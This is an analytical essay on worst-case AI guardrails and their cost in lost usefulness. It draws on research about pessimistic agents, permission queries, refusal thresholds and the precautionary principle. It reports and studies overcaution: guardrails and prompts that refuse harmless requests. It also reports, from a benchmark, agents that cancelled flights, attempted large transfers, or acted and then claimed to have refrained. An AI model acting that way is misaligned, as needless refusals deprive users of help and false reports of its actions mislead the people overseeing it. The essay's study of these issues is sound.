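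If q is 0.01, a designer who wants a 95% guarantee needs a β of 0.9995. A β of 0.95 gives 1 − 0.05/0.01 = −4, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions for a long initial period, so that the true model has a high posterior when the agent takes over. This helps only up to a point, because the ratio of the twin's probability to the true model's never changes. If the prior favours short programs and E takes 20 extra bits to describe, the twin will always be about a million times less probable than the true model. The agent then needs a β within one twenty-millionth of 1 for the same guarantee, even if it is nearly certain how the world works.

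The proof works for all sufficiently simple events at once, so nobody has to say what E is or agree on whether it counts as harm. The same agent avoids causing a first death, a first bankruptcy and a first breach of a patient's wishes, but it also avoids being the first to cure a disease. Harms that take longer to describe are harder to guard against.

The theorem covers only first occurrences. Once the mentor has sent a whole record to a relative, the theorem no longer rules out the agent sending another. It might still rule out sending the record of a patient who had refused, if no such record had been sent before. Cohen and Hutter describe no experiment, and the agent can be computed only for very simple sets of models.

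### Which questions to ask

The mentor acts for the agent, but an agent could also ask a person for permission and then act for itself. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, worked out which permissions are worth asking for. Their robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. It sorts the features of the building into those it may change, those it must not change and those it doesn't know about, and it treats the unknown ones as forbidden until somebody gives permission. From fastest to slowest, the main routes are:

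| Route | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet gets dirty |
| Past the first box | First box moves, inner door opens |
| Past the second box | Second box moves, inner door opens |
| Around both boxes | Inner door opens |

The building also has a third box and another door, but the robot's best plan would never change them, whatever the person allowed, so asking about them would waste time. To find the relevant features, an algorithm plans with no unknown feature forbidden, notes which features the best plan changes, then forbids those features and plans again. Four features are relevant here, giving 16 possible combinations of forbidden features, and the algorithm can skip 11 of them.

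Some answers help the robot much more than others. Permission to dirty the carpet gives it the fastest route, so it doesn't need to ask anything else. A refusal about the inner door rules out three routes. Permission to move the first box doesn't help unless the robot may also open the door.

If the person will answer only a fixed number of questions, the robot picks the set with the smallest *regret*, which is how far the set could fall short of the best one. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. Their method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with less computing. Its advantage over simpler methods was greatest when all ten carpets mattered and the robot could ask about four.

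The 2018 robot already knew one safe route and looked for a better one. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot starts without a route it knows to be safe. It asks one question at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. In the paper's example, two routes share one feature, such as a door. The first route also dirties a carpet, and the second moves a box. There is a 50% chance that the person allows the robot to use the door, and a 60% chance each for dirtying the carpet and moving the box.

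It is tempting to begin with the carpet, because the person is more likely to say yes. Doing so takes 2.24 questions on average. Beginning with the door takes only

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7,

because a refusal rules out both routes immediately. Finding the best question exactly becomes slow as the number of features grows, and took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. Zhang and colleagues' approximate methods did nearly as well in far less time.

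### How far questions recover what caution forbids

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the key to solving their problem. Alice's robot could learn from a single answer whether the strange terrain is lava or gold, which it could not learn from any amount of further driving on lava-free maps.

An answer is most useful when it settles many cases. With the driving rules, if the agent learns that (0.6, 0.6) is safe, it can mix this with the other two demonstrations, which expands its permitted behaviour from a line to a triangle. If it learns that (0.6, 0.6) is unsafe, it can also rule out (1, 1) without asking. The point (0.6, 0.6) is a mixture of (0.4, 0.4), which is safe, and (1, 1). Mixtures of safe behaviours are always safe, so (1, 1) must be unsafe.

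Such inferences need an assumption about how cases are related, here that the rules are linear. Zhang and colleagues mostly assume the opposite extreme, that permission to dirty one carpet is no evidence of permission to dirty the next. They mention that if all boxes are alike, the robot needs to ask about only one. In a hospital, somebody would have to decide whether a patient who lets the assistant talk to his wife has also agreed to let it talk to his daughter. Asking about the daughter would settle it but would mean another interruption.

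The agent's rule for acting on incomplete answers also matters. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) combined planning with questions about the reward. In its tests, plans that minimised the largest possible regret came much closer to the best plan under the true reward than worst-case plans did.

None of this work provides much information about how much attention questions take. Zhang and colleagues reject asking about every unknown feature as "unbearably tedious", but they measure the burden by counting questions, which a simulated user answers. By that measure, "May I open this door?" adds as much to the burden as "May I tell your daughter that you have cancer?" A count also leaves out the possibility that, after forty questions, a busy nurse may start approving requests without reading them.

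Mistaken answers are a more serious problem. The 2020 method assumes that the person understands each feature and answers correctly, and after a yes the robot may change that feature freely. If a person wrongly gives permission 5% of the time, independently for each question, and the agent asks about ten things it should leave alone, the chance of at least one wrong permission is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An agent could reduce this risk by treating a yes as uncertain evidence, as Alice's robot treats her written reward, but it would then have to refuse some actions that people had expressly allowed.

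Cohen and Hutter raise a related difficulty, which is that a mentor may not recognise a disastrous sequence of actions, even one too complicated for the mentor ever to have carried out by accident. Their agent therefore has its mentor choose actions instead of approving plans. Yudkowsky's idea of flagging unusual steps for the user lacks this protection.

An agent also cannot ask about something missing from its model. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model does not include the damage. The proposed remedies are to let the agent learn from users' feedback and to change the environment. Such feedback often comes after some damage, which may be acceptable when the damage is a dirty rug.

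### Do language-model agents stop and ask?

The agents in these experiments had an explicit list of things they were unsure about. A language-model agent gets an instruction in ordinary words and tools for sending messages or moving money, and has to notice the uncertainty for itself. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models notice such uncertainty.

Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one version of each task, the agent has everything it needs and should go ahead. The other version differs in one respect that makes going ahead wrong, such as an ambiguous request, a contradiction or a broken tool, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero.

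| Model | All pairs correct | Ambiguous-action pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 19.2% |
| Average of all 17 models | 45.7% | 38.9% |

GLM-5 scored highest on ambiguous actions but still got nearly half of the pairs wrong. Inability to do the work explains only part of this, since the models' accuracy on these pairs was 37 percentage points higher when they should act than when they should stop. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried each task once, so small differences between models mean little.

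When the right response was to stop, the agents did so properly in 59.9% of runs. In 19.7% they went ahead without objecting. In another 17.8% they took no harmful action but never told the user that anything was wrong. In the remaining 2.6%, the most worrying cases, the agent acted and then claimed to have refrained. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer five million dollars, and only the low balance of the simulated account stopped them.

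A planner like Cohen and Hutter's would become more cautious as the possible loss grew. Liu and colleagues found no sign of this in language models, which stopped correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of the tasks that were only requests for information. In 74% of the failures where the warning appeared during the task, the agent had already received it from a tool and carried on, so missing information was not the main problem.

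The benchmark tests whether agents notice that something is wrong with a task. It doesn't ask them to compare interpretations of harm, so it bears on the worst-case rule only indirectly. Language models wrote the tasks, though three human reviewers each judged at least 94 of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. The models tested date from before May 2026, and newer ones may do better. From one generation to the next, Claude models gained 13 points at stopping when they should, and Gemini models gained 22. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, however, newer models were better at completing tasks but worse at stopping.

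Liu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian in which a separate checkpoint examines each tool call before it runs, so the system does not rely on the agent to stop itself. If the instruction is incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority, the checkpoint blocks the call and has the agent ask the user, check the fact or hand the task over. In the hospital, it could hold back the patient's record until somebody confirmed that the emergency contact was supposed to see it.

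## How much usefulness does the caution cost?

If a checkpoint holds back a patient's record until somebody confirms the recipient, and the recipient turns out to be the right one, the hospital has lost a few minutes. One false alarm hardly matters. But a guardrail that checks each action against many interpretations of harm has many chances to raise a false alarm, because the worst-case rule flags an action if it is harmful under any one of them.

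Suppose that a guardrail has 20 interpretations and that each forbids 5% of useful actions, meaning harmless actions that somebody wants done. The share that the worst-case rule forbids depends on how far these mistakes overlap:

| Overlap between the mistakes | Useful actions forbidden |
|---|---|
| All 20 interpretations forbid the same actions | 5% |
| Four groups of five, identical within a group and independent between groups | 1 − 0.95^4 = 19% |
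| All 20 are independent | 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% |
| No two forbid the same action | 20 × 5% = 100% |

In the independent case, 14 interpretations are enough to forbid more than half of all useful actions. For 20 interpretations to forbid no more than 10% in total, each could forbid only about 0.5%.

When interpretations of "harm" overlap, guarding against more of them blocks few additional useful actions but also adds little protection. Five wordings of "bodily injury", for example, forbid much the same actions. Adding a privacy interpretation protects patients against a different kind of harm, but it also leads to new mistakes, such as blocking a message to an ambulance crew, which no interpretation about injury would block.

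A designer could forbid an action only if it exceeds the harm threshold on at least two interpretations, instead of one. With 20 independent interpretations, that lowers the share of useful actions forbidden from 64% to 26%, and requiring three lowers it to 8%. But the assistant could then cause a harm that only one interpretation covers. In the first hospital example, sharing the record exceeded the threshold only on the widest of the three interpretations, so the two-interpretation rule would have allowed it.

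False alarms also add up over the steps of a task. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 5% of useful steps, each independently, an agent gets through a 20-step task without interruption only 36% of the time. Real mistakes are probably less independent, since a guardrail that allows one appointment reminder will usually allow the next.

None of these percentages measures usefulness. If the forbidden 5% includes every dose change and the permitted 95% consists of reminders, the hospital has lost most of what it wanted from the assistant.

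### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game where the most valuable actions are also the most dangerous. The game is a version of the *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses which slot-machine arm to pull without knowing the payoffs. The agent has 10 arms and at most 25 pulls, and it can see which of ten features each arm has. An arm's average payoff is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. Each pull pays that average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

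Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists corresponds to a theory. The agent starts with all the theories equally likely and updates its beliefs after every payoff.

In this game, a payoff above a fixed limit causes an explosion, which counts as harm and ends the game. Bengio and colleagues set the limit at about 4.1, the best arm's average payoff, averaged over many games. An arm that averages exactly that much explodes half of the time. An arm that averages one point less explodes on 16% of pulls, and one that averages two points less explodes on about 2%. The researchers compare this setup to a user whose profits conflict with safety.

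They ran four guardrails, each of which rejects an arm if its estimate of the chance of an explosion is above the threshold:

- The *cheating* guardrail knows the true theory. No real system could use it, but it gives the others something to aim for.
- The *averaging* guardrail weights the estimate of every theory by its posterior.
- The *plausible-set* guardrail takes the highest estimate among the theories that α lets into the set.
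- The *cautious-theory* guardrail applies the rule for independent data, although the data in this game are not independent.

If a guardrail rejects all ten arms, the game ends. The results cover 10,000 games:

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 0.1 | Generally higher than averaging |
| Averaging | None at low thresholds, many at higher ones | Generally lower than cheating |
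| Plausible set, α near 1 | Many | Rises with the risk, then starts to fall at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Plausible set, middling α | Close to averaging, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Close to averaging, sometimes lower and sometimes higher |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few | Low |
| Cautious theory | Few | Low |

When α is near 1, the guardrail rarely rejects anything. The agent collects more reward by taking more risks, until it dies so early in so many games that it has no time to collect any. When α is near 0, the guardrail rejects almost everything, even at the higher thresholds.

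Even with the cheating guardrail, many agents die at a threshold of 0.1, because the threshold applies to each pull separately. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times dies in 93% of games, and one that takes a 1% risk 25 times still dies in 22%. To keep agents alive for the whole game, a designer therefore needs a much lower threshold than would seem sensible for a single pull, and a lower threshold causes more false alarms.

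The first pull shows why rejection is nearly total. If α is below 1/1,024, the plausible set contains every theory before the agent has seen any payoffs. For every arm, there is at least one theory under which all of its features pay. An arm with five features then has a worst-case average of 5 and an 81% chance of exploding. At a threshold of 0.1, only arms with two features or fewer pass.

The next table shows the consequences at that threshold. The figures follow from the rules of the game, not from the simulation. An "acceptable" arm is one whose true chance of exploding is at most 10%.

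| Guardrail at the first pull | Arms it permits | Acceptable arms it rejects | Permitted arms that are too risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Averaging | 38% | 43% | 21% |
| Worst case over all 1,024 theories | 5% | 90% | 0% |

The worst-case guardrail makes no dangerous mistakes here, but it rejects nine out of every ten acceptable arms. In 57% of games it rejects all ten arms, and the game ends before the agent has learned anything. More evidence would shrink the plausible set, but the agent gets evidence only from pulls the guardrail permits.

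A larger α is a poor solution. At α = 0.1, the set contains only ten of the 1,024 theories before the first pull. All the theories have the same posterior then, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides which ten. The theorem also guarantees nothing in this game once α exceeds 1/1,024, the prior of the true theory.

In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues measured how often the plausible-set guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. The agent chose arms at random for 10,000 games, with no rejections and no deaths. For larger values of α, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this good overall record came from the less dangerous arms. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of arms with a true harm probability of 0.5.

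In this game everybody agrees what an explosion is, and the payoffs gradually eliminate the false theories. When the meaning of "harm" is uncertain, the loss of usefulness may last longer, because no amount of evidence can distinguish between interpretations that predict the same events, and the guardrail will keep blocking the useful actions they forbid.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They bound how far the guardrail can underestimate harm, but not how far it can overestimate it. However much data there is, some simple theory that fits all of it may still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design, might reduce the overcaution.

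### Programs with hidden flaws

Some of the lost usefulness comes from ignorance, and no choice of α or threshold will restore it. The standard example is a *zero-day*, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains a research plan by David "davidad" Dalrymple, asks how a formal world model would detect an action that exploits one. Would the model have to include every possible zero-day, or could a simple but conservative model output "maybe a zero-day" whenever the AI did something the model doesn't cover?

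A later commenter on the web forum LessWrong, discussing the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, thought the conservative version would fail. If the world model can't distinguish safe code from code with a zero-day, the commenter wrote, "we'd never be able to run any code", and making that distinction would probably take nearly as much intelligence as the AI itself has. On this view, being conservative gains little, because the hard part is building a model that predicts the world well.

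A guardrail that can't distinguish two programs gives them the same probability of harm, so it has to permit both or reject both. Suppose one program in a thousand contains a dangerous flaw that the guardrail can't detect. A threshold above 0.001 lets all thousand run, and a lower one stops them all. The worst-case rule also stops them all if, for each program, the plausible set includes the theory that it is the flawed one.

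A defender of the framework replied that the world model has to predict only the variables in the safety specification, and only for the outputs that the AI may produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate, and cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure, under certain assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. Similarly, a fairly simple model might be enough to prove that an AI will never communicate outside a trusted channel.

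The critic agreed that such checks are useful but doubted that they apply very widely. Anything in the world can affect the variables that matter for safety, so predicting those variables may be as hard as predicting the world. The critic compared this to building a text predictor only for scientific papers in lower case, which would be no easier than building an ordinary one. The critic also argued that a new world model is unnecessary where ordinary engineering tools can already check an output. The defender offered the counterexample of a detailed model of the human body, which might show whether a new chemical is harmful to swallow. No such model exists yet, but it would need detailed information about bodies and little about anything else.

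Judging actions instead of programs also helps. To permit an action, a guardrail needs evidence that the action is very unlikely to exploit a flaw, which is easier to get than evidence that the program has no flaws.

The defender's answer seems right for narrow specifications. Without knowing anything about patients' families, a hospital can check that its assistant never sends a record to an address outside an approved list. But whether a disclosure will harm a patient depends on who the relatives are, what the patient has told them and what the patient wants. A guardrail that can't distinguish which patients would object must treat them all alike, unless it can ask. So the objection is stronger against broad interpretations of harm, which designers add when they worry about missing something.

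The critic's second objection asked, "If we're conservative over a million models, how will we ever do anything?" The reply, in the same discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, was that theories can differ in detail and still agree on what matters. For example, a building picked at random from anywhere on earth almost certainly has a door and a roof, even though any particular floor plan may have a probability below one in a million.

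This is the first row of the opening table, where the interpretations coincide. But the example supports averaging better than it supports the worst-case rule. A guardrail that averages would allow sheltering in the building because it is almost certain to have a roof. A worst-case rule that checks a million floor plans would eventually find a ruin, and one ruin in the plausible set would be enough to forbid everyone from sheltering in any building.

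### Moving the threshold or telling the difference

Language models have a similar problem on a much larger scale, because they decide whether to answer a vast number of requests, most of them harmless. When a developer reports that a new model refuses more harmful requests, the model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything.

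Suppose a model scores each request by how harmful it looks and refuses any that score above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of harmful requests follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1, the model answers 16% of the harmful requests and refuses 16% of the harmless ones. If a worried developer lowers the threshold to 0, the model answers only 2% of the harmful requests but refuses half of the harmless ones.

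| Distance between the curves | Cut | Missed harms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0 | 2% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 2% | 16% |

In the last row, the developer has improved the scoring without moving the cut, so the curves lie further apart. The model misses as few harms as in the second row and raises a third as many false alarms.

The result in the second row is worse when harmful requests are rarer. Suppose that 100 in every 100,000 requests are harmful. Moving the cut from 1 to 0 then stops about 14 more harmful requests but refuses about 34,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 2,500 needless refusals for each extra harm prevented. That might be worthwhile if the harm is a new biological weapon, but clearly not if it is a rude poem.

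Psychologists measure the two effects separately with *signal detection theory*. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(98%) is about 2. Then

discriminability d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Discriminability (d′) is the distance between the curves. The criterion (c) is the position of the cut relative to the halfway point, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily. From the first row of the table to the second, d′ stays at 2 while c falls from 0 to −1.

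Adding an interpretation to a plausible set raises the worst-case estimate for some actions and never lowers it for any, so it can only turn permissions into rejections. Using a stricter cutoff has a similar effect, but adding an interpretation works better if the new interpretation mostly catches harmful actions. An interpretation that catches a tenth of the harms missed so far and one useful action in a thousand is probably worth having, but one that catches a tenth of the missed harms and a tenth of the useful actions only makes the guardrail stricter.

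### What instructions change

Developers often add instructions to a model's *system prompt*, the text it receives before the user's request, to make it safer. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested whether such instructions change how readily a model refuses or how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. One kind told the model to answer directly where possible, another to refuse requests that might enable harm, and others to ask about unclear intentions or to rely on evidence.

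Each kind of prompt came in three levels of detail. A vague prompt named only a priority, such as safety. An explicit one also stated when the priority applied. The most detailed version added a default for uncertain cases, such as refusing if unsure whether a request is safe. That default is about as close to the worst-case rule as a plain instruction can get.

The prompts mainly changed the criterion, the threshold at which a model refuses. All 13 models refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts, where the criterion averaged 0.30, than under the "answer" prompts, where it averaged 0.55. After accounting for the model and the level of detail, the kind of prompt explained 29% of the remaining variation in the criterion, but only 8% of the remaining variation in discriminability. Where discriminability did differ, it was slightly higher under the "answer" prompts than under those that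 asked for evidence or clarification.

More detail had a similar effect:

| Level of detail | Discriminability d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| Explicit, with a default | 2.41 | 0.36 |

The differences in discriminability are small enough to be chance, so the instruction to be careful did not reliably make the models better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. For a model with exactly these average values, going from the vague prompt to the most detailed one would cut missed harms from 25% to 20% and raise false alarms from 4.6% to 5.8%. Many developers would accept this modest increase in false alarms.

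Discriminability varied far more between models than between prompts, which suggests that most of the improvement has to come from the models. The comparison is rough because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt, while ten open models answered 850. One changed answer could move their refusal rates by three points or more. The analysis also measures whether models refused rather than whether they recognised harm, so a model that spots a harmful request and offers a safe alternative counts as not having refused.

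Changing the model itself can reduce usefulness more than prompting does. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) trained a small add-on with AI-written advice and stories based on Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. At its normal strength on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the add-on raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. An older method, which pushes the model's internal activity in the direction associated with refusing, raised them by about as much. The test used harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals, so the increase in everyday use would probably be smaller.

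Lowet and Kurzeja found that turning up the add-on's strength increased both resistance to attacks and needless refusals. But against attacks spread over several messages, one version of the add-on gave a better combination of the two than the older method did at every strength they tried, so a better safeguard of this kind can improve the tradeoff.

### Weighing the likely readings of a request

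A language model can also be uncertain about what a user means. Somebody who asks how to open a locked car has probably lost the keys but might be a thief. The worst-case rule would refuse as long as theft is a plausible reading. A model that weighs the readings would compare two costs, and refuse if

(chance of a thief) × (harm that refusing prevents) > (chance of an honest owner) × (cost of refusing the owner).

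If one sender in a hundred is a thief, refusing is justified only if the harm prevented by refusing the thief is at least 99 times the harm of stranding an honest owner. It probably isn't, since a thief can find the instructions elsewhere. If one person in a hundred who asked for help with a dangerous virus wanted to start an epidemic, the same formula would favour refusing, because the harm is so much larger. The formula separates two requests that the worst-case rule treats alike. But it requires estimates of the chances and harms, and an error in any of them can change the answer.

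A model also has more choices than a guardrail that only accepts or rejects requests. It could ask whose car it is, or recommend a locksmith. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted such replies separately, since standard tests often treat a clarifying question as a refusal. Instructing models to ask for clarification raised the share of clarifying replies from 32% to 47%, while instructing them to give safe help raised the share of safe help only from 2.8% to 6.8%. A small language model labelled the replies, and one human rater who checked 105 of the labels agreed with only 69% of them. Most disagreements were about safe help, which is apparently hard to recognise.

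Developers publish rules for cases like these. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow them, using language models both to write the test requests and to judge the answers. When each developer's own model did the judging, Anthropic's models followed Anthropic's rules in 82% of cases, OpenAI's followed OpenAI's in 76%, and Google's followed Google's in 64%. The requests were chosen to range from easy to difficult, so the figures don't describe ordinary use, and newer models may do better.

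Some of the apparent failures came from the rules. OpenAI's rule on imminent physical danger required the model to try to prevent the harm while avoiding advice that could injure somebody if it was wrong. The model was to admit its lack of expertise, suggest precautions and give only generic advice. This compromise between answering fully and refusing is meant to limit the damage from a mistaken answer while still giving the user some help.

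Most models scored badly on this rule, but when Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations, they found that models were losing points for trying to help people in danger. In one test, the judges marked several models as breaking the rule because the models had explained how to perform CPR. The instructions were more specific than the rule's wording allowed, but they might have saved the person's life. A guardrail that treated the literal wording as a plausible interpretation, and then applied the worst-case rule, would have blocked the instructions.

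## What happens when every option is harmful on some interpretation?

Blocking the CPR instructions would have harmed the person whose heart had stopped. Refusing usually only makes the system somewhat less useful, but it is also a choice, and its results may count as harm on some interpretations. If doing nothing is too harmful on one interpretation and every alternative is too harmful on another, the worst-case rule forbids everything the system could do.

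### Whether to tell a patient

Suppose a patient's test results show an incurable cancer, and the hospital assistant can tell her or withhold the diagnosis. One plausible interpretation of harm is severe distress. The assistant puts the chance of distress at 0.50 if it tells her and 0.45 if it doesn't, because she will probably guess or find out later. Another plausible interpretation is acting against her wishes, which nobody has recorded. The assistant thinks there is a 0.05 chance that she would rather not know, a 0.40 chance that she wants to be told, and a 0.55 chance that she has no settled wish. The threshold is 0.10, and all the numbers are invented.

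| Option | Severe distress | Against her wishes | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Withhold | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The worst-case rule forbids both options. Here the distress interpretation would forbid both by itself, but a set of interpretations can also rule out every option even when each one permits something. If withholding carried only a 0.05 chance of distress, the distress interpretation would permit only withholding and the second interpretation would permit only telling, so no option would satisfy both.

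The patient will still either learn her diagnosis or not. A guardrail that checks outgoing messages and rejects them all in effect withholds the diagnosis, without assessing that choice. The assistant could ask whether she wants to know, but the question itself suggests bad news.

### Minimax and minimax regret

If the assistant has to do something, it could choose the option with the smallest worst case. Under this rule, called *minimax*, it would withhold, because a worst case of 0.45 is lower than one of 0.50. A designer who kept raising the threshold until an option passed would get the same answer.

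Another rule is to choose the option whose largest *regret* is smallest, where regret is how much more harmful an option is than the least harmful option on the same interpretation. For distress, withholding is the least harmful option, and telling has a regret of 0.05. For the patient's wishes, telling is the least harmful option, and withholding has a regret of 0.35. The rule therefore selects telling, because its largest regret is only 0.05.

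Each rule involves a judgement. Minimax treats a chance of distress and an equal chance of going against the patient's wishes as equally bad. If the designer thought going against the patient's wishes was a third worse than distress, withholding's 0.40 would count as 0.53, and minimax would select telling. Minimax also bases the choice on a 5-point difference in distress and ignores a 35-point difference in the other column.

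Minimising regret disregards the distress that the patient will probably suffer either way, which seems sensible if nobody can prevent it. But the result depends on which options are available. Suppose the assistant could also have the patient sedated and tell her family instead, with a 0.10 chance of distress and a 0.60 chance of acting against her wishes. The rule would not select this option, because its largest regret is 0.55. But adding it reduces the lowest available chance of distress to 0.10, which raises the largest regret for telling the patient to 0.40. The largest regret for withholding the information stays at 0.35, so the rule now selects withholding.

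The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a general theory of worst-case choice in 1989. They describe a person who cannot settle on one probability distribution and so keeps a set of them. The person finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set, then picks the option whose lowest figure is highest. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent chooses among plans in the same way. This rule, called *maxmin expected utility*, ranks options instead of rejecting them, so it never rules out every option.

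In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, a person is unsure about the facts but has a single utility function, which settles how bad each outcome is. The assistant is unsure which outcomes are bad, so it has no common scale until somebody supplies one. If we again treat the two harms as equally bad, we can use the theory to represent the assistant's uncertainty as a range of weights for the distress interpretation.

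If the weight on distress ranges from 30% to 70%, telling has an expected harm of at most 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.365, and withholding has at most 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.435, so the assistant tells her. If the weight ranges from 0% to 100%, the maximums are 0.50 and 0.45, so it withholds. The choice switches once the top of the range exceeds 87.5%. Minimax over interpretations is the extreme case of the theory, where the range is 0% to 100% and the assistant takes seriously the possibility that only distress matters.

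### The precautionary principle

Regulators face a similar problem when they follow the *precautionary principle* of guarding against a possible harm before science has established it. Weak versions only rule out using a lack of certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under a strong version, stated in a declaration by a European conference on the seas, even a small doubt about safety is enough to stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough.

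The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) takes the strong version of that principle to require regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. A risk counts if it has minimal scientific plausibility, much as an interpretation of harm counts if it is in the plausible set. Many critics object that such a principle is too expensive, but Sunstein's objection is that it "leads in no direction at all", because regulation also creates risks that the principle forbids.

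The American limit on arsenic in drinking water is an example. Keeping the old limit of 50 parts per billion might, in the worst case, kill over a hundred people a year. Lowering it to 10 would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. Spending that much may also cause deaths by leaving people poorer. One estimate is a death for every $7.25 million spent, or nearly thirty for $200 million. Sunstein does not endorse this estimate, and other researchers dispute it, but his argument only requires it to be plausible. A strong precautionary principle must guard against every plausible harm, so it forbids both limits.

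Regulation can also deprive people of benefits or replace one risk with another. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but delays good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more coal burning. Ground-level ozone seems to damage health, but there is also evidence that it reduces skin cancer and cataracts, so the principle both requires strict limits on ozone and rules them out.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people ignore some of the risks. They notice losses more than forgone gains and tend to think of nature as benign. A guardrail could likewise seem to give clear guidance if its designers listed the ways a message can hurt a patient but overlooked the harm of not sending one.

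Defenders of the principle can adopt a weaker version that takes inexpensive precautions and compares the dangers on each side. Sunstein doesn't object to this version, but it weighs harms instead of letting any possible harm veto an option. Defenders can also argue that officials neglect distant and uncertain environmental risks, so a rule biased toward preventing those risks corrects for the neglect. Sunstein accepts that this sometimes works, but it doesn't help with nuclear power, where both using it and forgoing it carry environmental risks.

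A subtler reply is that the principle is really minimax, meant for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. On the arsenic figures above, minimax would choose the stricter limit, since thirty deaths are fewer than a hundred. Sunstein answers that minimax is a different principle, which people should defend openly as such. He adds that it diverts resources to the least understood risks, because ignorance makes their worst cases look larger, and that gathering information may be better than preparing for the worst. His point about ignorance probably applies to interpretations of harm too, since a vague interpretation makes more outcomes look like possible harms than a precise one.

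In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), Sunstein recommends balancing costs against benefits. Doing so also requires judging which harms matter and how much. A critical review in America Magazine points out that if regulators measure benefits by what people will pay for safety, they value the lives of people in rich countries ten times as highly as those of the poor.

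### The paralysis argument

Sunstein's argument depends on treating inaction as a source of harm like any other. Many moral philosophers instead hold that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it. They usually also think the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. In *The Paralysis Argument*, William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen (2019) contend that these two principles together forbid almost everything except doing as little as possible.

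Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. If one of them conceives a child that day, a delay of milliseconds is likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. By one estimate, an act that slightly changes 700,000 days in people's lives has probably altered the timing of a conception. One drive may not affect that many days, but it still carries a significant risk of changing who is born. If a different child is born, everything that person does is a result of the drive, including any fatal car accidents. The effects spread to later generations, and in time the drive may cause thousands of deaths and prevent thousands of others.

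Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drive to buy milk causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000, and that reasons against causing a death count twice as much as reasons for preventing one. The balance is 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000, and the benefit of getting the milk is too small to offset that. If the driver had stayed at home, other people would have died instead, but the driver would only have allowed those deaths, not caused them.

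MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to rolling enchanted dice for a dollar, where a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. Most people who accept the two principles would refuse to roll. So Sunstein's principle forbids every course, but this argument permits sitting still because it treats the harms of inaction more leniently.

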